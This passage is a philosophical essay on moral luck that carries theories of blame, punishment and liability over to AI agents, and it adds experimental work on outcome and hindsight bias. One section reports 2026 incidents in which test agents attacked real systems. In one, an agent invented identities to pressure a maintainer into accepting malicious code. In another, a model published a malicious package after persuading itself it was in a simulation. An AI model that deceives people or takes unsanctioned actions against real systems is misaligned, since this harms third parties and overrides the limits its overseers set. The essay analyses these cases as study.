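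The evidential reply may not explain everything. Nagel's parent, rushing upstairs to the bath, already knows what he did, and still expects to judge himself much more harshly if the baby has drowned. The outcome could still be some evidence for him, since people can be unsure how careless they were. But Wolf removes that doubt by stipulating that her two truck drivers had equal reason to check their brakes and neglected them equally, and it still seems to her that the one who killed a child ought to feel worse. Richards's supporters can reply that she has trouble setting aside the ordinary link between harm and fault. The formula above doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies only to decision quality. Anyone who thinks a person can deserve blame for more than the quality of her decision can accept the formula and still blame Killer more.

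### Feeling worse without deserving more blame

Wolf calls the view that equal recklessness deserves equal blame the rationalist position, and the view that a driver who causes harm deserves more blame the irrationalist one. She mostly sides with the rationalists but thinks they leave something out. In her example, the driver who killed a child has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other driver gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning and immediately makes an appointment to have his brakes fixed. He sleeps well, though he never neglects his brakes again.

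If the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally to blame, it seems they should blame themselves equally. But it would be appalling if the driver who killed a child reacted like the one who merely read about it, and slightly unbalanced if the lucky driver had the nightmares. Wolf sees no reason, apart from the theory's appeal, to think that both should feel something in between. She also points out that "equally blameworthy" doesn't specify how blameworthy. People can rank wrongs roughly, but nobody has a scale for converting a degree of fault into the proper amount of guilt.

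Wolf then imagines that the unlucky driver is a consistent rationalist. He admits that he should have had his brakes checked, and says that thousands of people are just as negligent every day and that he is no more a murderer than they are. This may all be true, but Wolf still finds it disturbing that the driver treats the child's death as having little to do with him, as if nothing outside his own will could be part of his life.

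Wolf thinks he lacks a virtue that has no name, the willingness to take responsibility for what one does and for its consequences beyond what an impartial observer could demand. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was at fault. The same offer from a bystander would be generous but a little puzzling. The head of an agency may likewise take the blame for harm that the agency's practices have caused. Wolf defends the trait partly as a kind of generosity and partly as a healthy recognition that people affect one another by accident as well as by choice. Taking on more responsibility is not always better, and as with other virtues, a person has to judge how much is right.

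On Wolf's view, people equally at fault deserve equal blame, but someone who causes harm should do and feel more in response. Both firms in the cleanup example should therefore stop allowing the shortcut, and an outsider should think equally badly of both, but only one of them has customers to apologize to. Wolf also thinks that friends of the unlucky driver are right to tell him how large a part luck played, even though they would be alarmed if he didn't need to be told.

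Darren Domsky objects that Wolf has described only part of what people think. They want the unlucky driver to feel worse, but they also judge him to be more blameworthy. Wolf could reply that this judgment is mistaken, and Richards's point about evidence would help explain the mistake. Michael Moore's objection is harder to answer. If the driver who killed the child is right to blame himself more, Moore sees no good reason to deny that he deserves more blame.

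Wolf considers two answers. The first is that guilt for the fault and agent-regret for the harm are separate feelings, and only agent-regret should grow with the harm. She thinks this separates them too neatly, because they blend in someone whose negligence has killed a child. She prefers to say that a degree of fault never determines a precise amount of self-blame, so the harm can properly influence how much guilt a person feels without changing how much that person deserves. This keeps her position consistent, but it depends on a distinction Moore does not accept, between deserving blame and being right to blame oneself.

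### The case for blaming the unlucky agent more

Moore points out that people resent those who succeed in causing harm more than those who fail, feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves, and feel, when making a choice, that its consequences will affect how good or bad it was. He thinks the best explanation of these reactions is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Richards and Wolf explain the reactions differently, so Moore needs a further argument.

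Moore also argues from the ordinary meaning of "luck". Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way from the same distance. One hits his target, and an unusually strong wind deflects the other's bullet. In ordinary speech, the gunman who hit his target wasn't lucky, and he was in control of what he did, although he did not control the wind. Moore says people usually use "luck" to mean something freakish, far from the normal course of events. He thinks that morality is immune to freakish luck but not to every factor outside a person's control, and that Nagel has confused the two. Defenders of the Control Principle can agree that freakish events excuse people, but still point out that the principle seems right in itself and explains many everyday excuses.

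Michael Otsuka also keeps part of the Control Principle. He thinks that someone is to blame only if she could have avoided blame altogether. But once she has chosen to take a wrongful risk, how much blame she deserves can depend on the outcome. A careful driver who kills a dog is blameless. If a reckless driver kills a dog, its owner can reasonably resent her more than the owner of a dog she narrowly missed can. On this view, the firm that allowed the shortcut cannot complain if bad luck increases its blame, because it could have required the careful route. A follower of Zimmerman would answer that the dead dog's owner can resent the driver for more things, and that his stronger resentment is understandable but not justified.

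Anyone who takes Moore's or Otsuka's side must also explain exactly how results add to blame. Nagel's rough rule of multiplying fault by harm is one attempt, but it fails when the harm is zero. Steven Sverdlik has argued that a better theory will be hard to find.

The parity argument is meant to avoid relying on intuitions about results. In Moore's version, all luck is alike, so if it is morally irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere. But people do deserve blame for some things, and luck affects all of them, so it can't be irrelevant everywhere. Luck in results therefore matters too. Hartman doubts the first step, because there may be relevant differences between kinds of luck. His own argument targets only philosophers who exclude luck in results because they think counting it would be unfair.

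Those philosophers think it fair that Merely Reckless deserves more blame than Works Tonight, although only a call from an employer separates them. Hartman suggests that two conditions make it fair:

1. *Dependence.* Someone is blameworthy for an event only if it depended at least partly on something she freely did or failed to do.
2. *Fair opportunity.* Someone is blameworthy for a wrong action only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid it.

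Merely Reckless meets both conditions for driving drunk, and Works Tonight, who did not drive, meets neither. Killer meets both for the pedestrian's death in much the same way. The death depended on her free choices, and she could have avoided it by not drinking or by arranging a ride, since everyone knows that drunk drivers kill people. Merely Reckless killed nobody, so she meets neither condition for a death. Hartman concludes that if the conditions make luck in circumstances fair, they also make luck in foreseeable results fair. He adds that results are in one respect fairer than circumstances, because anyone can avoid the risk of killing a pedestrian while drunk by not driving drunk, but nobody chooses which temptations she will meet.

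The conditions are necessary for blame, but Hartman doesn't claim that they are sufficient, so they show that it *could* be fair to blame Killer more, not that she deserves it. Hartman's opponents can also exclude luck in results for a reason that Lewis gives, which doesn't depend on fairness. When luck leads one person into temptation and spares another, the two end up acting differently, whereas the luck of hitting or missing changes only what follows from their actions. Killer and Merely Reckless made the same decision, one that Works Tonight never had to make. Someone who thinks that blame is for decisions therefore has a principled reason to exclude luck in results but not luck in circumstances.

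No Start shows how hard it can be to draw an exact line between resultant and circumstantial luck. Hartman notes that if actions are purely mental events, No Start did the same thing as Merely Reckless, and the dead engine affected only the result. If driving is a bodily action that takes place on the road, she never drove, and the dead engine is part of her circumstances. The same problem would arise if a sandbox blocked an AI agent's broad delete command. Judged by decision quality, the agent did as badly as one whose command went through, because it had no reason to expect the block.

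In another version of his argument, Hartman compares three would-be assassins. The first sneezes before she can pull the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third kills her target. He thinks that the first is less blameworthy than the second and, by analogy, that the second is less blameworthy than the third. Dana Nelkin replies that the sneeze makes no difference to blame, so the analogy gives no reason to think the bird does. Circumstances do clearly seem to matter in other cases, such as that of the man who left Germany for Argentina before the Nazis took power, but those cases are much less like a bullet hitting a bird. Eduardo Rivera-López answers the parity argument by saying that people should accept only the luck they need. They could not hold anyone responsible for anything if they excluded luck in circumstances, but they could easily manage without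 luck in results. Hartman replies that Rivera-López assumes what he has to prove, that people should accept moral luck only where they cannot do without it.

Philip Swenson defends the fairness of circumstances by arguing that people in different circumstances can have the same expected desert. Suppose Alice finds a drowning child and rescues him, while Claire, who would probably have done the same, takes a walk and meets nobody. Only Alice had a chance to earn praise, which seems unfair, but she also risked blame. If there was a 90 percent chance that she would rescue the child, and the rescue earns her 10 units of praise while walking on would have earned her 90 units of blame, her expected desert was 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's. Hartman doubts that praise and blame are precise enough for such sums to be equal for everyone.

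If equal expectations were enough for fairness, luck in results would be fair too, because Killer and Merely Reckless faced the same odds when they got into their cars. Swenson can answer that Alice's own free choice decided whether she ended up with praise or blame, whereas a passer-by decided it for Killer. But Lewis used the idea that people who take the same risk are treated equally if they face the same odds to defend a legal practice he found very hard to justify.

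### Punishment as a lottery

Many legal systems punish attempted murder less than murder. Lewis imagines that Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy out of malice and try equally hard, but only Dee hits. The law executes Dee and gives Dum a short prison sentence, though they were equally wicked, put their victims in equal danger and are equally likely to be dangerous in future. Punishing success more can't deter it separately from the attempt, because people who try to kill make no further choice about whether to succeed. The extra punishment isn't needed to discourage a second try either, because the law could punish two attempts more than one.

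A legal system might have practical reasons, unrelated to desert, for punishing successful crimes more than failed attempts, such as balancing deterrence against privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the suggestion that people then wrongly infer from the law that the successful criminal deserves more punishment. Lewis asks whether the practice could be just. He imagines a court that sentences every attempted murderer, successful or not, to a risk of death equal to the risk he imposed on his victim. He then changes this system step by step into the existing one.

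1. The criminal draws straws on the steps of the gallows. If he exposed his victim to an 80 percent risk of death, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and if the risk was 40 percent, from four short and six long. Short means death and long means freedom.
2. An official draws for him before the trial and keeps the result secret until the court has convicted him.
3. The official announces the result immediately.
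4. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously when they know that the defendant has won.
5. Instead of drawing straws, the official reenacts the crime exactly, with a stand-in for the victim. If the stand-in dies, the criminal loses.
6. The original crime serves as its own reenactment. If the victim died, the criminal loses and dies too. If the victim lived, the criminal serves the short sentence.

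Lewis claims that no step makes a significant difference to justice, and that the last system is the one that already exists. An advantage of this system is that nobody has to calculate the risk, because the criminal automatically faces the same odds as his victim. On this account Dee is no guiltier than Dum. He has lost a lottery, and people think him guiltier only because the event that decides his punishment is also the harm he did. Lewis notes that if the victim's risk were exactly 50 percent, a state could reverse the rule and execute the criminal when the victim lived, at the risk of confusing people. Nobody would then conclude that Dum was the worse man.

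A heavy fine for destroyed records and a small one for a harmless shortcut would work the same way. Both firms would face the small fine for certain and a 2 percent chance of the heavy one, and the regulator would not have to believe that the unlucky firm had made a worse decision.

Whether the lottery treats criminals equally depends on whether equal odds are equal treatment. Lewis argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker objects that some criminals die while others go home, and asks what could be more unequal. The other replies that luck made the difference, that the criminals knew about the lottery when they committed their crimes, and that people are happy to use lotteries to share out a benefit or burden they cannot divide. The first speaker calls this "grim sophistry". Lewis thinks that the defender of the lottery is winning the argument, but that truth and justice are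 somehow on the other side. He concludes that the existing practice is most likely unjust and that he doesn't understand why.

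## What an AI system's results are used for: blame, testing, training and compensation

A court that ran Lewis's lottery would punish a murderer more than a failed murderer without thinking the murderer any guiltier. People who judge an AI agent by its result can also have different aims. Suppose the cleanup agent takes the shortcut and destroys its firm's customer records. A customer may blame the agent. An engineer may count the run as a failed test, because she wants to know how well agents of this kind make decisions. The developers may train the model to avoid such commands. And the customer may want somebody to pay for what he lost. The luck in that result is a problem for some of these responses but not for others.

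### Whether an AI system can deserve blame

People judge the destruction of a house differently depending on whether a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being did it. Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), starts from this comparison and distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, and a responsible moral agent can also be responsible for doing so. Semler thinks an AI system could in principle be a moral agent, even without consciousness, but that no present system is one. In Semler's view, present systems can't act intentionally because they have no mental states, and they have very little of the required moral competence.

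Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, also denies that AI systems are moral agents, mainly because of what they control. She uses three conditions for holding an agent responsible, from the philosophers List and Pettit. The agent must face a choice that could be good or bad, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might meet all three when it chooses what text to write, but that would make it responsible only for single passages, not for patterns of harm that build up over many of them. A model that writes that one action is better than another also hasn't carried out either action.

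That last point is weaker when applied to an agent with tools. When the cleanup agent issues a delete command, the command runs, and the agent could have checked the files first. Dai's other objection is stronger. Holding someone responsible means doing something, such as imposing a penalty, to shape her future behavior. The only thing anyone can do to a model is improve it, and Dai doubts that this amounts to holding it responsible.

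*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that agents are responsible only for actions that express their commitments and that they can regard as their own. Someone who lies is open to blame because they have committed themselves to a course of action, but someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. Keshet thinks language models have no commitments, because their words have meaning only for the people who read them. In this they are like a thermometer, which malfunctions when it shows the wrong temperature but doesn't make a mistake.

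A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually picks one partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different behavior. Keshet denies that this randomness is a kind of choice. If the cleanup agent takes the careful route in seven rollouts and the shortcut in three, on his account it chose neither. An evaluator can still judge the seven decisions better than the three, since Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs against standards without treating the model as their responsible author.

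Keshet's description of training is out of date in one respect. He writes that models learn by predicting the next piece of human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, but developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which they score outputs sampled from the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex this way. Keshet could reply that rewards don't give a model commitments of its own either, but he would need a further argument.

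Other philosophers use a less demanding standard. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) follows Daniel Dennett in holding that even a fully determined system could have free will if it responds to reasons. People gave the model its values, but Porter argues that the values can still be genuine if the model can reason about them and act on them coherently. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela studied two agents built on language models and concluded that generative AI has goal-directed agency, makes genuine choices and controls its actions. Martela draws partly on the work of Christian List, who also co-wrote the three conditions that Dai uses to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

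*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) points out that both camps assume the question is whether the system itself has the properties that make something an agent. They disagree about which properties those are. The cleanup agent is at least a candidate for blame if responding to reasons and controlling one's actions are enough, but probably isn't if it also needs commitments or mental states of its own. Even Martela's conditions concern control over actions, and the agent has no control over whether a needed file lies in the path of its command. So if it can deserve blame, the dispute about the two negligent drivers applies to it too. If it can't, bad luck can't add to its blame, and the dispute is only about the people behind it.

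### What testing and training need from a result

An engineer can test an AI agent without taking a view on its moral agency, just as a mechanic can test brakes without blaming them. She needs only a standard for telling good decisions from bad ones. She wants to know how the agent will behave in its next thousand cleanups, so luck in the result of this one is measurement error. The result is still useful evidence if she can't see how the agent worked, for the reasons Richards gives about reckless drivers. If she is testing whether the agent can finish the job at all, she has to check whether it did.

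Developers give a model low scores in training to change what it does next, not as retribution for what it did, though people sometimes call such scores punishment. Developers can therefore respond to losses that were nobody's fault. If an agent acts carefully but destroys a file that no reasonable check would have flagged, it made no bad decision, but its developers now know about files of that kind and can train it to look for them.

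Luck can still do a lot of damage in training, because developers who reward a lucky shortcut make it more likely in every later copy of the model. Lewis's lottery may be fair to the unlucky criminal because the odds are equal, but this defense doesn't apply to training, since rollouts have no claim to fair treatment.

Dai asks what anyone could do about a model that already behaves as well as possible and still causes harm. For training, the answer may be nothing, in line with Otto's advice to leave the process alone after an unlucky loss. But changing nothing doesn't help the customer who lost their records.

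### Who pays for the loss

In Waldron's (1995) *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, two drivers named Fate and Fortune each look away from the road for a moment to read about a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune looks back and drives on. Fate hits a motorcyclist, Mr. Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, uses the story to separate how much Fate is to blame from whether he must repair the harm. Fate's lapse was very ordinary. Keating cites a 1970 US government study of drivers in Washington who had not had an accident in five years. On average, they made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

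In *Legal Luck*, Herstein uses the title phrase for cases in which someone's legal rights, liabilities or guilt depend on facts outside her control. In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, Zipursky finds parallel problems in criminal law, in tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, and in ordinary moral thinking. According to *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007), Waldron and Christopher Schroeder have condemned tort law as morally arbitrary because liability depends so much on luck.

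But compensation gives a reason to let results count that doesn't apply to blame. People can blame Fate and Fortune equally without leaving anyone a loss to cover, but somebody has to pay Hurt's medical bills. If Fate doesn't, Hurt or somebody else will have to, and Hurt wasn't careless at all. Tony Honoré's theory of outcome responsibility explains why Fate might be the one to pay. As a *Book Review* of his *Responsibility and Fault* (1999) summarizes it, intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for what follows, which is not the same as being at fault. Luck can therefore make a person responsible for a result without making him a worse person.

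This doesn't show that Fate should pay the whole bill, because all careless drivers, including Fortune, could share it. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* objects that present law lets luck produce different liability for similar wrongs and different compensation for similar losses. For example, Hurt can collect because the driver who hit him was careless, but someone with the same injury from a careful driver may get nothing.

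Keating's solution is enterprise liability, which charges the cost of accidents to the activity that regularly produces them, whether or not anyone was at fault. Nagel had called strict liability, meaning liability without fault, an irrational moral position. Keating replies that strict liability holds people accountable for harm their agency caused, not for fate alone, while negligence law also requires that their agency was faulty. He also thinks enterprise liability reduces the effects of moral luck, since accidents that are nearly random for one driver are predictable for driving as a whole.

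Accidents involving AI agents may suit this approach well. If the cleanup agent takes the shortcut once for each of 10,000 firms, and the runs are independent, about 200 firms will lose data, and the total will usually be between 170 and 230. Each firm faces a small chance of disaster, but the developer, or an insurer covering all 10,000, can predict the total cost fairly well and build it into its price. The runs may not be independent, though, because a flaw in a new version of the model can affect every copy in the same week. The developer then has bad luck on a much larger scale.

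It is harder to say how the developer and the firms that deploy the agent should divide the cost. Voyiakis, writing about moral luck and accident law, considers it indisputable that institutions may make someone repair a harm only if it is connected to that person's agency in the right way. The developer trained the model and the deploying firm gave it access to the records, so both have some connection to the harm. The firm's connection is stronger if it turned off a safeguard, and the developer's is stronger if the agent ignored a clear instruction. In either case, whether any loss occurs still depends on luck.

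### What the people who oversee agents owe

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop an account of responsibility around examples like that of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her letters and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She can't check dozens of messages an hour without losing the benefit of the agent, so she oversees it mostly by setting its rules beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards. They argue that even if she did both well, she must answer for the harm, meaning that the people affected can demand her reasons. She isn't necessarily to blame, because she may be able to show that her instructions were adequate, or admit a gap in them and give a good excuse.

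The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that a person can't be answerable for a harm she had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she can be, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm.

On Baum and colleagues' account, who must answer for the cleanup, and how, depends on what the manager did. If she carelessly allowed broad delete commands, she can be blamed. If she forbade them but the agent ran one, the system's provider must answer for the failure. If she took every reasonable precaution and a file was lost anyway, she still owes the customers an explanation. She and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same loss, because one's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. They leave compensation as a separate question, and their account covers a person overseeing an agent, not a whole firm.

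They acknowledge that their scheme redistributes moral luck instead of abolishing it. Part of the overseer's luck is now whether her rules happened to cover the cases that came up. They hold that she must answer for those cases however they turn out, but luck can affect whether she has a good answer.

It is less clear what the manager who finds the records gone should feel. She is somewhere between Williams's lorry driver and the spectator sitting next to him, because she set the agent to work but didn't choose the command. *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams 2014) is mainly about how a person should conduct herself given her relation to an outcome, not how others should treat her. On this approach, the manager can think it her place to apologize and help restore the records without accepting that she did wrong. If the skeptics about AI agency are right, the agent can't feel agent-regret,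 and she may be the closest person to the harm who can. The danger is that a company could let her carry the regret for choices its executives or the developer made.

### Three standards for a rule

A firm that forbids its agents to destroy needed data has to decide what counts as breaking the rule. It could count destroying the data, taking an unreasonable risk that the agent should have foreseen, or taking such a risk knowingly. The table applies these standards to the cleanup, including a case where the agent took a shortcut without working out the odds, although it could have.

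| What happened | Actual harm | Foreseeable harm | Known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, odds known, data intact | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Shortcut, odds known, data destroyed | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Shortcut, odds never checked, data intact | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Shortcut, odds never checked, data destroyed | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Careful route, destroys a file no reasonable check would flag | Breach | No breach | No breach |

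The actual-harm standard is the easiest to apply, and it can guide an agent that calculates well. If such an agent is penalized the full 100 points for each loss, it will avoid the shortcut. But an inspector who applies the standard to each run separately will pass 98 of every 100 shortcuts and will sometimes penalize a careful agent.

Under the foreseeable-harm standard, someone has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Helmreich and Pritchard describe the usual legal test, the Hand formula, which compares the burden of preventing a harm with the harm's probability multiplied by its severity. In the cleanup, the burden of the careful route is a lower chance of finishing, 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 points. The expected harm from the shortcut is 0.02 × 100 = 2 points, 25 times the burden, so the shortcut is negligent. Under the formula, the shortcut is negligent whenever the harm's severity exceeds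 4 points, the same threshold as when comparing expected scores.

Such sums need care because, as Keating argues, a risk that is rational to run for oneself can be unreasonable to impose on others when the people who benefit aren't the people who get hurt. If destroyed data counted as only 3 points of harm, the formula would permit the shortcut, because the expected harm of 0.06 would be less than the burden of 0.08. But the customers might reasonably object, because they would risk losing their records while the firm got the faster cleanup.

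The known-risk standard comes closest to what most people mean by recklessness, but it rewards an agent for not checking for risks. It also requires evidence of what the agent knew, and the agent's written reasoning provides some but may be incomplete. The foreseeable-harm standard doesn't reward ignorance, and it is the only one of the three that fits the definition of decision quality, which covers what the decider should have known. It is therefore the best of the three for a rule that tells an agent what to do. The actual-harm standard is more useful for deciding who pays compensation.

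### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 two organizations discovered that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real targets. One was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

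Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and it could have left the project alone. It didn't control the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended scope. Other agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior. The agent also had no control over the maintainer. If a less careful maintainer had approved the code, the agent's decision would have been no worse. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

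The exercise was informative as a test because AISI counted what the agents attempted. If it had counted only the harm it found, all 122 runs would have looked the same. But 19 actions in 10 runs isn't a reliable rate, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The other organization was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models chose how to search for their target and whether to continue when it began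 to look real, but they had no control over whether the test was connected to the internet. Since the connection was open before they acted, this was strictly luck in their circumstances, but it had the same effect as luck in results, because conduct that would have been harmless in an isolated test became a real breach.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled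 comparison.

If we judge by actual harm, the research model that stopped broke the rule and the agent that tried to deceive the maintainer did not, which is surely the wrong way round. Under the foreseeable-harm standard, the deception was wrong, and so was Opus 4.7's conduct, at least once it recognized that the system was real. Mythos 5's conduct was probably wrong too, because it went to such lengths to publish its package that, according to Anthropic, a human participant would likely have realized this was no longer just a test. The research model is easier to defend, since it had been told there was no internet access and realistic targets are common in such tests, although Anthropic thinks it also went further than it should have.

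The known-risk standard is harder to apply. It may excuse Mythos 5 for persuading itself to abandon a conclusion it had already reached. In the case of the deceived maintainer, AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The people who ran the tests also made decisions. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which resembles the virtue Wolf describes, but it and its partner could have checked the connection carefully beforehand. AISI had less excuse in one respect, because such harm was easier to foresee when its agents acted, between 25 and 28 July, than in April, when Anthropic's earliest incidents occurred. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and reached a real company's systems, and within two days Anthropic had begun reviewing its old tests and stopped its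 cyber evaluations. AISI's agents didn't break out of anything, since the connection was open by design. But AISI says that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models' capabilities advanced.

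## How knowing the result changes what people and language models say about a decision

Readers of AISI's incident report know that its agents acted against real targets, and may find the open internet connection more obviously careless than they would have a month earlier. Two effects could explain the change. Outcome bias is rating a past decision by its result when the result adds nothing to what the decider could have known. Hindsight bias is thinking, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. A reader who agrees that the risk looked small beforehand, but still thinks worse of AISI for taking it, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

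### One operation with two endings

In five experiments with undergraduates, Baron and Hershey tested whether people follow the decision analysts' rule that later information is irrelevant to a decision's quality. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have surgery that would relieve his pain but that kills a small percentage of patients. His physician decided to operate. In one version the surgery succeeded, and in the other the man died. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

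Students rated a physician's decision higher when the patient survived, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had. They also judged decision makers whose choices turned out well to be more competent, and were more willing to let those people decide for them. When judging bets for money, students rated a choice higher if the option the person turned down had a bad result.

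When Baron and Hershey asked some of the students whether results should affect such ratings, they said no, though results had affected their own. Results may have affected the ratings partly because knowing a result makes the arguments on one side easier to think of. After the man dies, the danger of surgery comes to mind more readily than the pain it might have relieved.

The effect also appears in a much larger and more varied sample. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the surgery case to 2,058 people in the United States as part of a survey of about 500 questions. Each person read only one ending. People who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision more favorably on average than people who read that it had failed. The difference appeared again when the same people answered the same question about four weeks later. The study probably underestimated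 the effect, because the risk was higher in the version that ended well, and someone who went by the risk alone would have preferred the decision that ended badly.

### Thinking that the result was predictable

Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on hindsight in 1975. He gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four ways it could have ended. He told some readers that a particular ending had occurred and did not tell the others how the war ended. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Readers gave an ending a higher probability if Fischhoff had told them it was the real one, and they were largely unaware that this had changed their estimates. Asking them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending did little to reduce the effect.

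Later researchers have found the effect many times. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, and mentions research on malpractice claims and accident investigations. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias whether the same people or different people gave the estimates with and without knowing the outcome. When they reversed the usual order and asked people who already knew the outcome to judge as if they were looking ahead, the estimates fell, so people can undo at least some of the effect on request.

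Hindsight bias can make a reviewer unfair to an agent even if the reviewer never counts the loss against it. Suppose finishing a cleanup in time scores 1 and destroying needed data scores −100. An agent uses a delete command that finishes in time with probability 0.98 and destroys needed data once in 2,000 runs. Its expected score is 0.98 − 0.0005 × 100 = 0.93, higher than the careful route's 0.90, so using the command was a good decision. If the command does destroy the data, and the loss leads the reviewer to think the risk was about one in 500, the expected score becomes 0.98 − 0.002 × 100 = 0.78. That is below the careful route's score, so the same decision looks reckless.

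Some increase may be justified, since a loss is evidence about the command, but hindsight bias pushes the estimate further than the evidence allows.

### Whether the effect is a mistake

Results affect some moral judgments more than others. Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people's ratings of how wrong an action was depended mainly on what the actor believed and wanted, while their ratings of blame and punishment also depended on the harm the actor caused.

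Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery reported in 2019 that the effect of results on blame depends heavily on whether participants can compare a lucky person with an unlucky one. When each participant read about only one of the two, results affected ratings of wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. When participants read about both, the vast majority judged the two people equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. Results still affected ratings of punishment more than the other ratings.

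Kneer and Machery traced the difference between the separate groups to judgments of probability. Participants who read about a harm thought it had been more likely to happen, so they thought the person more negligent and blamed her more. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń later found the same pattern in ten more experiments with about 2,000 people. They also tested three ways to weaken it, and at least some of them helped.

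Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise. Nagel started from the observation that people blame a negligent driver who kills a child more than an equally negligent driver who hits no one. If people blame the two equally once they consider them together, their considered judgments agree with the Control Principle, and the difference in blame comes from misjudged probabilities. These results fit Richards's idea that people treat harm as evidence of carelessness, but they suggest that people often give that evidence too much weight.

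Defenders of moral luck can reply that showing participants two stories that differ only in a chance event encourages matching answers, perhaps because participants guess that the experimenter is testing their consistency. The results for punishment also suggest that some of the effect remains when people compare the cases. Moore could add that people who rate the two drivers equally are applying an attractive principle that their own guilt and resentment contradict. These replies defend Moore's theory better than Nagel's starting point, because Nagel relied on what people ordinarily think, and it now seems that many people think otherwise when they see both cases.

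The dispute matters less for ratings of decision quality. Baron and Hershey's students rated a physician's decision, not how much he deserved to suffer for it, and they already had all the information he had. Both sides can therefore treat the result's influence on those ratings as an error.

### Blaming robots and AI agents

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how luck affects blame for an artificial agent. Their 513 participants each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In a dry season many people nearby fall seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertilizer washes out and nobody does.

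Jarvis's knowledge strongly affected how much participants blamed each kind of agent. The weather had no significant effect on blame overall, but its effect differed between agents. Participants blamed an ignorant employee or company more if people fell ill than if the rain prevented any harm, but they blamed the robot less. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once someone has been hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible.

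The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant for a robot that knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant for one that didn't (p = 0.078). Only about 43 people read each version. The experiment also took place before language-model agents became common, and people may now have different expectations of AI.

The blame people assign also depends on who chose the harmful method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money, and varied how much the system decided for itself. Participants rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, from 0 to 100.

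| Who decided what | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Blame shifted sharply toward the AI when it chose to hack, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. By analogy, a manager would get most of the blame for lost records after ordering the broad delete command, but less blame than the agent after asking only for a clean data store.

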